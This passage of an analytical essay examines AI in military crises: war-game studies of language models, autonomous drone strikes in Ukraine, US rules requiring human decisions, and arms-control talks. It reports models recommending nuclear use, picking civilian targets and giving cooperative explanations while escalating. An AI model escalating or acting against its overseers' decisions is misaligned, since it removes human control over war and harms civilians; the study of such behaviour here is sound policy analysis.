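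Panda and Reddie also attribute to Payne the claim that training with human ratings makes models more likely to escalate. Payne suggests roughly the opposite, that this training made GPT-5.2 more restrained, though a deadline could overcome that restraint. GPT-4-Base, which never had this training, fits Payne's view better.

### What a fair comparison with people needs

None of this shows that a model would do worse than a person in the same position. The closest test is *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), which gave the same war game to 214 national security experts in 48 teams and, separately, to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. In the game, an American aircraft carrier group meets many small Chinese militia boats near the Taiwan Strait. The players advise the president and set rules for a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second round, the weapon has misfired and killed Chinese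 crew members, and the players must plan what to do next.

Each model played 80 simulated games in a given set-up. The newer models were less like the experts: GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. The newer models were more cautious than the experts in preferring to hold fire unless fired upon, but less cautious in being readier to let the AI weapon pick targets. Telling players that the weapon was less accurate had no significant effect on the models or the experts.

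The models were much worse at imitating individual people. When Lamparth and colleagues had a model write out a team's discussion, the imaginary officials agreed with one another in what the researchers call "farcical harmony". Describing every member of a team as a strict pacifist, or as an "aggressive sociopath", did not significantly change the team's choices.

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six newer models with American students in four simulations, including a dispute over Greenland and a trade war between the United States and China. The models made the same choice as the students 25% to 54% of the time in the first round and 16% to 33% in the second. The models' explanations stressed cooperation and stability even as their actions became more severe, so a model's stated reasons are a poor predictor of its actions.

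It is hard to tell whether 54% is high or low. The comparison covers 63 first-round decisions, or roughly one set of choices for each country or organisation, so each model had to match what one group of students happened to pick. If two groups of experts would agree only half the time, a model that agrees with one of them half the time matches it as well as another expert group would. A fair baseline therefore needs many independent human teams with the same briefing, options and time limit as the model, so that researchers can measure how much people disagree. The players should also be people who might really hold the job. Jensen and colleagues left out a human baseline because experts can disagree so starkly that the study would have needed a very wide range of them.

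Even a good baseline would compare a model with people in a game, not with leaders in a crisis. Officers in human war games have recommended strikes that presidents facing similar losses did not order. Panda and Reddie go further, arguing that games between models provide data only about models. That is a serious objection to using such games to predict what human leaders will do, but not to using them to test whether a model is fit to take part in a decision.

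### The same question asked twice

A model that handles context very well may still respond differently when asked the same question again. Jensen and colleagues asked each model every question five times, with the options in random order, and collected about 380,000 answers. On questions about escalation, all five answers matched only 43% of the time. For 24% of these questions, a model's five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options.

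In one case, Meta's model Llama recommended threatening conventional force four times and using it once. If its true rate of recommending force is one in five, the chance that it would do so at least once when asked ten times during a crisis is about 89% (1 − 0.8^10). A minister can ignore an adviser's occasional bad answer, so it may do no harm, but an autonomous weapon might act on such an answer.

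Software can score well on single tries and still judge the same scene inconsistently. In a hypothetical case, a weapon's software might judge 97% of scenes correctly on a single look but only 85% correctly on every one of several looks.

The lower figure matters more for a weapon. All the errors fall on the 15% of scenes that the software judges inconsistently, so it is wrong about those scenes one time in five (3 ÷ 15). An army that tested each scene once would expect its weapon to fail 3% of the time, but a drone on patrol judges the same scene repeatedly. In ten independent looks at one of the inconsistent scenes, it would make at least one mistake about 89% of the time. Across all scenes, its chance of making at least one mistake approaches 15% as the number of looks grows. If the mistake is to fire, the earlier correct decisions to hold back do not prevent the harm.

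Engineers could require nine out of ten answers to agree before the weapon fires, which would filter out most random errors but slow the decision slightly. This rule would do little against a scene that misleads the model every time, and an enemy who can study the model will look for such scenes. The system would still be brittle, even though it would pass most ordinary tests.

Greater consistency would not be enough either. Of the eight models Jensen and colleagues tested, Google's Gemini was the most consistent on escalation, giving the same answer all five times on 72% of questions. It also chose to use nuclear weapons most often, though in only 1.9% of its answers.

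### From advising leaders to flying drones

All these models played leaders or advised them, while most military drones run small vision systems that recognise objects such as vehicles in camera images. These systems take in pictures, not diplomatic cables, so progress in language models does not help them tell a patrol from an invasion. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) warns that the debate about killer robots has distracted people from the software entering headquarters. One American programme, Thunderforge, uses language models to draft operations plans. In Drinkall's 90 simulations, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 all chose some civilian targets, Llama about 3.5 times per simulation and Gemini 0.9 times. This research is therefore more relevant to commanders who follow bad advice than to drones that fire by themselves.

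An army could put a larger model in a drone, or have a model at headquarters direct many drones. A model in a drone would have to interpret camera images, which none of these simulations tested because they described each situation in words. A model at headquarters would have better information but would depend on a radio link to the drones. If jamming cut that link, a drone would have only the information it had at launch and could not take account of a later ceasefire, however well the model could interpret such news.

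### Whose judgement it would be

Suppose engineers solve these problems, and a drone can follow the news and interpret the other side's signals. That would answer Scharre's complaint that machines miss context. If such a machine had been in charge at Vandenberg in October 1962, it would have identified a missile test as a bad idea that week.

But models that understand a situation can still respond to it differently. Payne had different pairs of models play the same crisis, in which allies were watching to see who backed down. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond hints about nuclear weapons, while Claude and Gemini were threatening each other's cities within 16 turns. The models all had the same briefing, but they put different weight on restraint and reputation. If Payne is right that GPT-5.2's restraint came from its training, the people who rated its answers for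 a company influenced how the simulated country behaved. A government using such a model could unintentionally change its crisis policy by switching suppliers or installing an update.

This objection differs from Scharre's, and better AI does not remove it. A machine that fires takes the choice between peace and war away from national leaders, whether it misread a radar signal or interpreted everything correctly and concluded that an attack was justified. Its owners may find the second kind of attack harder to disown.

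Leaders have always delegated to people with values of their own. General Grechko understood the situation in Cuba well and ordered the U-2 shot down anyway. A government can also test a model far more thoroughly than a general, for example by asking it 9,514 questions five times each. That is an advantage, though so far the tests have mostly shown how much the answers vary.

A government could get some of the benefit at less risk by requiring a person to order each attack and letting the machine only refuse or delay it if circumstances seemed to have changed. The machine's errors would then cause missed attacks instead of unwanted ones. An enemy who learned what triggered a refusal or delay would try to imitate it, and commanders in battle would be tempted to switch the feature off. The trade-off looks much better in a crisis, where an attack that comes an hour late usually does less harm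 than one that nobody wanted.

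## Autonomous drones in Ukraine: weapons that cannot be called back

A model at headquarters could not stop a drone it had no way to reach, however well it tracked a negotiation. In Ukraine, both armies jam each other's radio links, and both have worked on drones that can finish an attack without a link. Reports of two attacks there are among the best-documented claims that fully autonomous weapons have killed people. Both attacks took place in the middle of a war, so they aren't evidence of how such a weapon might start one, but they make it clearer which decisions operators can make before launch.

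### Ten drones near Bakhmut

The earlier attack reportedly took place around mid-2024 near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, in eastern Ukraine. It became public on 10 June 2026, when New Scientist published an interview with Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker. He said that ten quadcopters had flown to the front in "Terminator mode", searching for targets and attacking them with no connection to an operator and no video feed. According to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026), operators sent piloted drones to look afterwards and concluded that the ten had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

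The claim rests on Kokhanovskyy's word. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that Kyiv has not confirmed the test and probably won't, because official policy prohibits using AI in the final stage of an attack. Kokhanovskyy also has an interest in the matter, since he wants Ukraine to change its rules and is building a battery of 64 interceptor drones that need a person only at the last step, as Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports. However, he spoke at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy, where other officials said the government was discussing looser rules with defence companies.

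The Institute for the Study of War (2025), an American research group, wrote a year after the reported test that drones with machine vision still could not distinguish targets independently. That doesn't rule out Kokhanovskyy's story, because a drone programmed to attack everything it detects hardly needs to distinguish targets. The deaths are less certain than the flight, because nobody watched the attacks and something else on an active front could have killed the soldiers whom the piloted drones found. The attack also may not have been the first of its kind, since dev.ua, a Ukrainian technology site, mentions reports from 2023 of drones that found and attacked targets without help.

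Ukraine apparently did this only once. One academic New Scientist consulted inferred that the test had shown the military value of keeping people involved. That may be so, but Ukraine's own ban would also explain why the army stopped.

### A fuel station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed a 19-year-old student and two men, aged 41 and 48, at a fuel station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. The New York Times reported on 24 August that AI had guided the drone by itself. Its sources were Ukrainian drone experts, military officials and forensic investigators who had examined the wreckage, according to *NYT* (2026), a summary by the independent Russian news outlet Meduza.

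The drone was a Molniya, a cheap model that looks like a small aeroplane. It flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. The investigators found cameras and Nvidia minicomputers that cost a few hundred dollars each, but no antennas for contact with an operator. The Russians had not encrypted the computer, so the experts could examine the terrain images that kept the drone on course and code that they said showed what it had been trained to attack.

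The drone's code is the most important evidence, because the missing antenna shows only that nobody was steering. A drone without an antenna could be flying to set coordinates, as many older missiles do. The evidence that the drone selected a target comes from Ukrainian experts' reading of its software, and Ukraine is a party to the war. Reporters saw the wreckage of two similar drones and photographed the computers, but the newspaper did not show the drone that killed the three people. The evidence is still much better than it is for the attack near Bakhmut. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop.

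"Fully autonomous" describes the lack of supervision better than the choice of target, because a person had picked this fuel station and the drone was only to pick a propane tank there. Under the Pentagon's rule about a "specific target group", a lawyer could argue that the operator had chosen the target. If Kokhanovskyy is right, the drones near Bakhmut had far more freedom.

### Why jamming favours autonomy

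Most small attack drones send a camera picture to a pilot by radio. If a jammer blocks the signal, the drone may miss or crash. The Institute for the Study of War describes machine vision as Ukraine's answer to this problem. The software locks onto an object in the picture and keeps homing in on it after the link fails. Russia first used machine vision on the Lancet-3, a loitering munition, in the second half of 2023, though Western experts questioned how automated it was.

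A drone that locks onto a target its pilot has already chosen is still a semi-autonomous weapon, and Meduza says that this is the only way either army had used machine vision on a large scale. This method works only if the pilot can see the target before jamming cuts the link. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone that loses its link one kilometre from the target flies for 36 seconds without contact with its pilot, who can lock on beforehand. If the link fails 15 kilometres away, the pilot can't yet see the target, and the drone has to fly the remaining nine minutes without guidance from the pilot. The operator can load a building's location and picture in advance, but a truck may have moved, so the drone has to search for it or for something like it.

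Drones that don't transmit are also harder for radio detectors to find, and an army that doesn't need a pilot for each drone can launch more of them at once. These advantages would remain even if jamming stopped.

Armies can also get around jamming while keeping a human pilot in control. Russia also built drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, probably to avoid waiting for machine vision to mature, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. Jammers can't interrupt the cable, so the pilot sees the drone's video until impact. However, the cable limits the drone's range and can snag or break.

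### What operators settle before launch

Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) points out in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that once a drone has no link to its operators, only what they did before launch can count as human control. They can set a category of target, an area to search and a time to stop. In the attack near Bakhmut, the category was apparently anything in the area, while in Zaporizhzhia it was propane tanks at one station. Press accounts of the two attacks mention no set time limit, although a drone's battery always imposes one.

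The Zaporizhzhia drone failed to get round a building near the station and exploded before reaching the tanks, close to civilians who were sheltering, according to The Insider. Its operators had loaded pictures of the terrain and trained it to recognise propane tanks. They could not tell it who would be near that building when it arrived, and its instructions, as reported, did not account for bystanders. In Castellanos-Jankiewicz's words, the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". A pilot with a working video link would have seen the building and perhaps the people, and could have turned the drone away.

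Part of the failure was poor flying, which better software might correct. It is also far from clear that a pilot would have spared anyone, since the Russians had chosen a civilian fuel station in a city, and a direct hit on the propane tanks might have killed more people. The missing context helps explain why these three people died, but people made the decision to attack such a place.

### Less reason to attack the satellites

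Weapons that work without a communications link could also make a surprise attack less tempting. Suppose a country has 100 drones that depend on satellites. An enemy who strikes first and destroys the satellites might leave only ten of the drones usable. If the drones can find their targets alone, perhaps 80 remain usable, so the enemy gains much less by striking first. The threatened country also does not have to use its drones early for fear of losing contact with them, so the premium on haste that worried Schelling is lower for both sides.

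This can deter an enemy only if he knows about it. A government could show it more easily than Kennedy could have with his imaginary robotic ships, because it would be demonstrating an ability rather than a promise. It can switch off its own satellite links during an exercise and let foreign observers watch the drones hit their targets anyway.

The benefit is limited because an enemy can still bomb the drones at their bases, as Haas expected. Militaries can also get some of the benefit without letting machines choose targets, since a cruise missile needs no link to reach a fixed target that a person selected beforehand. Autonomy adds most against moving targets, such as ships and mobile missile launchers, which a weapon has to pick out for itself.

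### A ceasefire one hour into a patrol

The same independence makes it harder to stop fighting. Scharre compares the problem to the Battle of New Orleans. British and American negotiators signed a peace treaty in Ghent on 24 December 1814, but the news had not crossed the Atlantic by 8 January 1815, when a British army attacked the city and nearly 300 of its men were killed. The generals would probably not have fought if they had known about the treaty. Commanders can't call back a drone that has no receiver, even if they learn of a peace agreement immediately.

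Suppose a government sends out 40 fully autonomous drones at noon. Each can patrol for four hours, destroys itself when it attacks, and has a one in ten chance every hour of finding and attacking something that matches its instructions. By one o'clock, about four have attacked. The government and its enemy then agree to a ceasefire, and everyone who receives the order obeys it. The remaining 36 drones cannot receive it, so they keep searching until four o'clock and make about ten more attacks.

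The other government sees ten violations in three hours. It may have heard an explanation, but a government seeking a last advantage would offer the same one. If each attack has a 5% chance of ending the ceasefire, it has about a 40% chance of failing, even though both leaders want it to hold.

The negotiators at Ghent planned sensibly for slow communications. Under their treaty, the armies had to stop fighting only after both governments had ratified it, which took until February, so the Battle of New Orleans did not strictly break the peace. For captures at sea, they allowed a grace period of 12 days off the coast of North America and up to 120 days in the most distant waters. Two governments with drones in the air could agree that attacks by drones already on patrol would not count as violations until four o'clock. But each would have to disclose roughly how many drones it had out and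 for how long, and people would go on dying in the meantime.

The difficulty grows the longer a weapon can stay active. A small quadcopter like those near Bakhmut usually runs out of power in well under an hour, while mines can go on killing people for decades after a war. In Gulf News' *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?* (2026), Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations describes an anti-personnel mine as autonomous "in the sense that it explodes when someone steps on it".

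### Limits and what they cost

A time limit is the simplest remedy. If the 40 drones could patrol for only two hours, they would make about four attacks after the ceasefire instead of ten, and the chance of wrecking it would fall from about 40% to 19%. But the army would need more flights. Keeping one reusable drone over an area for 12 hours would take six two-hour patrols instead of three four-hour ones, and if the area is half an hour away, total flying time would rise by a fifth. A time limit also doesn't prevent harm before it expires, and the Zaporizhzhia drone probably did its damage within a short flight.

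A geographic limit can keep drones away from cities, shipping lanes or the other side's territory. An enemy who works out where the boundary runs can put launchers just outside it. The limit also depends on the drone being able to determine its position, and jamming often disrupts satellite navigation as well as radio links. Belarus blamed such jamming for the drones that strayed into Poland in 2025. Matching camera images to stored pictures of the ground avoids this problem, but works less well after snowfall or heavy shelling.

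The most effective limit is to make not attacking the default. Engineers could program each drone to hold fire and fly home unless it receives a short coded signal every 15 minutes. A brief code is much easier to get through jamming than live video, and a drone that only receives does not reveal its position. In the example, leaders would stop the signal at one o'clock, and the drones would make about one more attack. However, an enemy could disarm the whole patrol by blocking the signal for 15 minutes. This again gives the enemy a reason to start a war by attacking satellites and radio links, so the default loses some of the stability gained by making the drones independent.

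A government could avoid the worst of this trade-off by treating drones on patrol differently from those at base. Only the drones on patrol would always need the signal. If an enemy cut the links and attacked, leaders could launch the drones at base with orders to fight alone. The government would then lose the use of one patrol but not of the whole force, if the bases survived and leaders could still reach them.

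Armies have another reason to dislike drones that abort an attack and land, which is that the enemy can capture them. Some of the Russian drones in Zaporizhzhia failed to explode, and the Ukrainians recovered them largely intact. A commander who wants to keep his software secret will prefer a drone that destroys itself, and it wastes less money if it does so by hitting a target.

### From a war to a crisis

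Because Ukraine and Russia were already at war, a soldier near Bakhmut was a lawful target on most days, and an instruction such as "attack any military vehicle in this area" made at least military sense. In a crisis, the same vehicle is not a target until a country's leaders choose war.

Jamming is also a weaker argument for autonomy before fighting begins. Radio links mostly work in a crisis, and heavy jamming would be a hostile act that leaders could respond to. Leaders can therefore usually rely on weapons that need human approval to strike. But armies buy for the war they expect, so the drones a government has in a crisis will be the ones it built to fight without links. According to Small Wars Journal, a software update may greatly expand what a drone can do within a week, so a rival who knows the aircraft well may not know how it will behave.

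The ability to recall a weapon probably matters more in a crisis than in a war. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that, politically, people will probably have to "suffer and die for wars to end". By the time two exhausted governments agree to stop fighting, ten more attacks may not change their minds. In a crisis, there may have been no deaths yet, and leaders ease tensions by pulling forces back. They can't pull back a weapon that can no longer receive commands, so it could carry out the first attack of the conflict after they have promised to withdraw.

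Governments would also have very little time to find out what had happened. Small Wars Journal warns that weapons without a data link may leave no operator logs or video. The Zaporizhzhia case is more encouraging, because the wreckage contained the drone's instructions in readable form, which a radio intercept would not have revealed. But the victim held the wreckage, so a rival could call the findings fabricated. The public learned of the Zaporizhzhia drone's autonomy seven weeks after the strike, and of the Bakhmut test after about two years.

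## Rules that require a human decision: US law and policy, and the talks of 2026

A government that wants people to make the decision to use force has to settle who decides, how long before the shot they may decide, and what happens if circumstances change afterwards. Its rivals will want to know whether it follows the rule, but few of the rules that governments have written or discussed so far give them a way to check.

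### A missile defence that may not fire by itself

In the 1980s the United States planned to destroy Soviet missiles shortly after launch, partly with weapons in space. On 4 December 1987 Congress barred the government from supporting the development of command systems that would let such a defence open fire "except by affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority". A note in the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* summarises the ban, which covers the boost phase, when a missile's motors are burning, and the post-boost phase, before its warheads coast through space.

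A missile in its boost phase is easiest to see and still has all its warheads aboard, but the defence has very little time to decide whether to fire. The physicist Frederick Lamb (2026), in *The Golden Dome Proposal*, puts the phase at about three minutes, compared with 20 to 30 minutes for the flight through space. The defence would have to act on early satellite reports, the kind of evidence that misled the Soviet computer in 1983. The rocket might be carrying a satellite, or it might be a test like the one at Vandenberg in 1962. Shooting it down would destroy another country's rocket over or near that country's territory. Its leaders might think an attack on their nuclear forces had begun, which would give them a reason to launch their remaining missiles before losing them.

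Waiting for a person makes the defence more expensive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a missile burns for 180 seconds, that sensors need 50 seconds to detect and track it, and that an interceptor in orbit travels 4 kilometres a second. The area one interceptor can cover shrinks with the square of its reach, so a delay greatly increases the number needed:

| Time a person takes to decide | Time left for the interceptor | Its reach | Interceptors needed, compared with firing at once |
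|---|---|---|---|
| None | 130 seconds | 520 km | the same |
| 30 seconds | 100 seconds | 400 km | 1.7 times as many |
| 60 seconds | 70 seconds | 280 km | 3.4 times as many |

A government could avoid this drawback by having an officer authorise the defence in advance, for example against anything that rises from certain missile fields in the next hour. The 1987 wording arguably allows this. The officer would have made an affirmative decision, but before there was a missile to assess, much as a Harpy's crew launches the weapon before anyone has chosen a radar for it to attack. If the other side then announced a satellite launch, someone would have to remember to switch the defence off.

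Golden Dome, the missile defence system that President Trump ordered in January 2025, has made the rule relevant again. Congress has provided $24.4 billion for related work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025). The order calls for interceptors in space that would hit missiles in the boost phase, because interceptors on land, at sea or in the air could not reach them in time from safe locations, as the American Physical Society talk *The "Golden Dome"* explains. Contractors have finished the first stage of a competition to build the space interceptors. The Pentagon will decide on production only after contractors show that the interceptors work and are affordable, Air & Space Forces Magazine reports.

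The likely targets have changed too. In December 2024 the U.S. Code still set a policy of relying on nuclear deterrence against large attacks by near-peer powers, in practice Russia and China. The defence act for 2026 revised that policy to fit Golden Dome, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *FY26 NDAA Conference Text Legislative Summary*. A defence against Russian and Chinese missiles has to monitor those countries' launch sites, so a mistaken shot could destroy a rocket belonging to a country with hundreds of nuclear weapons.

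The 1987 ban is probably still law. The U.S. Code lists several neighbouring provisions as repealed in December 2024, but not this one. However, it describes the ban in the past tense, under a heading about the Strategic Defense Initiative, the 1980s programme. A Pentagon lawyer could argue that the ban lapsed with that programme, while a critic could reply that the ban's terms cover any boost-phase defence. The Pentagon's own view is unclear. Congress could settle this by restating the rule for Golden Dome. Even then, Russia could not tell by counting American interceptors in orbit whether an officer or a computer program would fire them.

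### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The Pentagon's general policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, covers far more weapons and is much looser. The 2023 version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A weapon must complete its attacks within a time and area that match its commander's intentions. If it can't, it must break off or get further instructions from an operator. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The exceptions include supervised weapons that defend bases and ships against sudden attacks.

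The directive does not ban any particular weapon, as an official said when the 2023 version came out, according to Breaking Defense. It also does not require a person to approve each target. A fully autonomous drone could comply if it passed the reviews and its commander chose sensible limits before launch. But a Pentagon official gave a stricter account in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, saying that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop".

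In a crisis, the weak point comes after launch. A drone can detect that it has left its permitted area and turn back, but it has no comparable way to detect that its government has opened talks. If it has no receiver, it also cannot get new instructions.

A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required it to review the policy every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The update may change the requirements described here, which are those of the 2023 version. CSIS wants the policy to cover the whole chain of software from sensors to an attack and to treat it as a weapon in its own right. Just Security recommends tighter definitions instead of an overhaul, because officials and critics use terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised" interchangeably.

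Senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that any policy on this technology may be outdated within six months, which is a fair argument for annual reviews. But with annual reviews, a rival that had worked out how American drones behave under one version of the policy would have to start again each year, and might assume the worst in the meantime.

Senator Ruben Gallego worried that the Pentagon would change the policy too quickly, and that taking people out of decisions to kill would make it easier to go to war. Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 version, was less concerned about the update because he trusted the military to insist on reliable weapons. But he wanted Congress to codify the human role in decisions about force. Even a reliable weapon could carry out an accurate attack at the wrong political moment.

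The Senate Armed Services Committee tried to spell out "appropriate levels of human judgment" in its draft defence bill that June. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would require weapons to allow supervision, to let operators intervene or stop an attack, and to keep records of how they selected targets. It would also prohibit using AI for a "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", but would not prohibit using it to choose nuclear targets. This prohibition goes further than the policy Congress adopted in December 2024, which says that AI should not compromise the principle that people must act to carry out a president's nuclear orders (reproduced by CustomsMobile). The bill had not reached the Senate floor when NOTUS reported on it before the September deadline.

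Read strictly, the draft would rule out drones like the one in Zaporizhzhia, which had no antenna, so no one could intervene. The committee probably did not intend this, because the same draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and military AI, and resistance to jamming is one of the main reasons to want such drones. A lawyer might also argue that a timer counts as a way to stop an attack.

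The draft's most useful provision for crises may be a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. It could expose faults that many weapons share and make known faults, such as the weakness in Patriot's identification system, harder to ignore. The Pentagon's testing office would have to check the weapons against "adaptive adversaries" in realistic conditions, but the administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

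### Changing the setting

The American Mind's *Machines Under Command* proposes to govern autonomous weapons with the three settings that air defence crews already use. A commander chooses the setting to suit the mission and the surroundings. An autonomous drone that met a rival's destroyer during a crisis might behave as follows:

| Setting | What crews may shoot at | What the drone would do |
|---|---|---|
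| Weapons hold | Only attackers, or targets they have specific orders to engage | Hold fire unless attacked or ordered to shoot |
| Weapons tight | Only targets they have positively identified as hostile | Fire if its programmers defined "hostile" as any ship of the rival navy |
| Weapons free | Anything they have not positively identified as friendly | Fire |

The essay makes a good case that this would clarify responsibility, because a setting is "a decision with a name and an owner". Commanders already understand the system, and it lets the degree of control vary from place to place. The essay would base the setting on how hard it is to tell enemies from civilians. It would allow the looser settings during a declared conflict in the Taiwan Strait, where warships are large and distinctive, but require weapons hold in the middle of Tehran.

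This test is dangerous before a war has begun. A destroyer in the strait is as easy to identify the day before the conflict as during it, but sinking it then may start the war. In a crisis, the setting should depend mainly on whether national leaders have decided to fight, and they should keep the authority to loosen it. The settings themselves would work well under this rule.

An army would also have to decide whether a machine on "weapons hold" may defend itself. In the essay, the term means that a person authorises each attack, but human crews on weapons hold may return fire. If two navies let their drones do the same, one mistaken shot could still start an exchange of fire. Commanders also have to be able to contact a drone in flight to make its firing rules more restrictive.

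### Five seconds

A person can formally approve every attack without really deciding anything. Automation bias makes this more likely, as the Patriot crews of 2003 showed. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wants Congress to guarantee operators at least five seconds before an autonomous weapon attacks. Commanders could waive the minimum, and it would not apply to defences that must react at once.

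Five seconds is long enough to notice that a symbol on a screen is in an odd place. A five-second minimum would also limit how fast a faulty system could do damage, because one operator could approve at most 12 attacks a minute. At that rate, 600 attacks would take 50 minutes, unless the army assigned more operators. But the minimum would not have helped the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, because the crew lacked good information more than time.

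The same problem arose early in the war in Iran, when, according to NOTUS, American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school that their data listed as a military facility, reportedly because the data were out of date. An officer with more time to review the target would still have read the same wrong label. To make human approval meaningful, an army would have to give operators a second source of information and accept that they will sometimes refuse to approve a strike. It could measure how well approval works by slipping false targets into exercises and counting how many the operators reject.

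An American minimum delay would slow only American weapons, whereas the five-second trading pause of 2010 stopped every trader at once. Commanders would therefore be likely to use their waivers in a severe crisis, when they fear that the other side will shoot faster.

The exception for urgent defence answers a serious objection, that some shots cannot wait for a human decision. It makes sense for a weapon such as Phalanx, which shoots at objects about to hit its ship. But boost-phase defence is urgent too, so a broadly worded exception could cover the same case for which Congress required a human decision in 1987. Calling a weapon defensive is therefore not enough to justify an exception. A better test is where the shot lands, because a machine that mistakenly fires at debris falling towards its own ship is much less likely to start a war than one that destroys a rocket over another country.

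### Geneva, November 2026

International talks have taken place mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, or CCW, which restricts weapons that cause excessive injury or cannot be aimed at soldiers alone. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Until 2026 its expert group's task was to "consider and formulate" the elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature" (CCW, 2025), which left open whether the instrument would be binding.

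The GGE on LAWS made some progress. In its *Rolling text* (2025), members provisionally agreed to describe a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. They adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. The UN General Assembly had asked them to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations".

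When the review conference met in Geneva that November, most states wanted to start those negotiations. Jurist reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol, and that campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that existing humanitarian law covers the weapons and that any talks must also respect states' defence interests.

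Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text weakened over five days. A clear majority first backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. By Friday afternoon delegates were discussing a "framework protocol" that would mostly restate existing law. At about two on Saturday morning the draft called only for negotiating "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", and left its legal force undecided. Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 both terms had been removed, and the conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

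The expert group has 2027 and 2028 to write this instrument, and the states will decide afterwards whether it becomes a binding protocol. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called the outcome a "significant step forward", while Løvold, who wants a treaty, thinks the process gives Russia and the United States a veto over any binding rule. They do have that veto, but a mandate to negotiate would not have removed it, because the treaty would also have needed consensus. The majority lost a commitment to aim for binding prohibitions but gained permission to draft a whole instrument instead of a list of elements.

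The adopted wording does not settle who must decide to use force, or when. Some states are already limiting what a future text could mean. Turkey, for example, said in another United Nations transcript that references to control and human judgment should not be read as requiring "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use.

A stronger treaty might do little for crisis stability, because the talks mainly concern humanitarian law. A drone that sinks a warship without harming civilians could follow every rule about telling soldiers from civilians and still start a war. Limits on how long and how widely a weapon may search for targets would both protect civilians and make crises more stable, so humanitarian campaigners and crisis analysts have some reason to work together.

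States that want binding rules could negotiate them elsewhere, as Løvold recommends. Governments did this with landmines in the 1990s, and the treaty greatly reduced the use of mines, though the United States, Russia and China never joined. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could restrain many armies and make the weapons less acceptable. But it would restrain those three countries, whose crises are the most dangerous, only if they chose to follow it.

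### Agreements between rivals

Rivals may find it easier to agree on how their machines behave than on which machines they may own. In *AI and International Stability*, a 2021 paper for the Center for a New American Security, Horowitz and Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" modeled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972. In the 1972 agreement, the American and Soviet navies agreed to signal their movements, to meet regularly to discuss complaints, and not to simulate attacks on each other's ships. Both navies kept their weapons and continued to follow each other at sea.

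An agreement for autonomous craft could set rules for how they pass foreign ships and keep armed drones out of certain areas. Horowitz and Scharre also suggested that states might mark their craft to show how autonomous they are. A government would have little reason to believe a marking, since it could be false from the start or become false after a software update.

Rules about movement are easier to check. Suppose two navies agree that armed drones will stay at least five kilometres from each other's ships. Each navy can measure the distance with its own radar, without seeing the other's code. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour would need three minutes to cover those five kilometres. If a drone came closer than the limit, the ship's captain would know something was wrong before it fired, and the two navies could talk.

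Compliance in peacetime does not prove what the software will do in a war, and a government planning a surprise attack would obey the rule until the last day. An opponent could also exploit the required distance, for instance by placing ships so that foreign drones could not pass without breaking the agreement. The rule would be more useful against accidents than against deceit, but it is still worth having because accidental escalation is the danger that autonomous weapons most clearly add.

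In September 2026, after a summit between the US and Chinese leaders, Washington announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios. Such a channel would let one government quickly tell the other that an attack was a malfunction. It would help only if the governments used it, and Pakistan complained that India had left their hotline unused in March 2022.

An apology alone would also prove little, because a government that had attacked deliberately could send the same message. Withdrawing its other drones would be stronger evidence. Suppose the victim thinks an accident and a deliberate attack are equally likely, and believes that a government would pull back its other drones 80% of the time after an accident but only 10% of the time after a deliberate attack. By Bayes' rule, seeing the drones withdraw would raise the victim's estimate of the probability of an accident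 from 50% to about 89%. A government can withdraw its drones only if it can still communicate with them, so the ability to recall them also makes an apology more believable.

The two leaders discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to the columnist Catherine Thorbecke, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said both countries should keep AI "always under human control". Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement.

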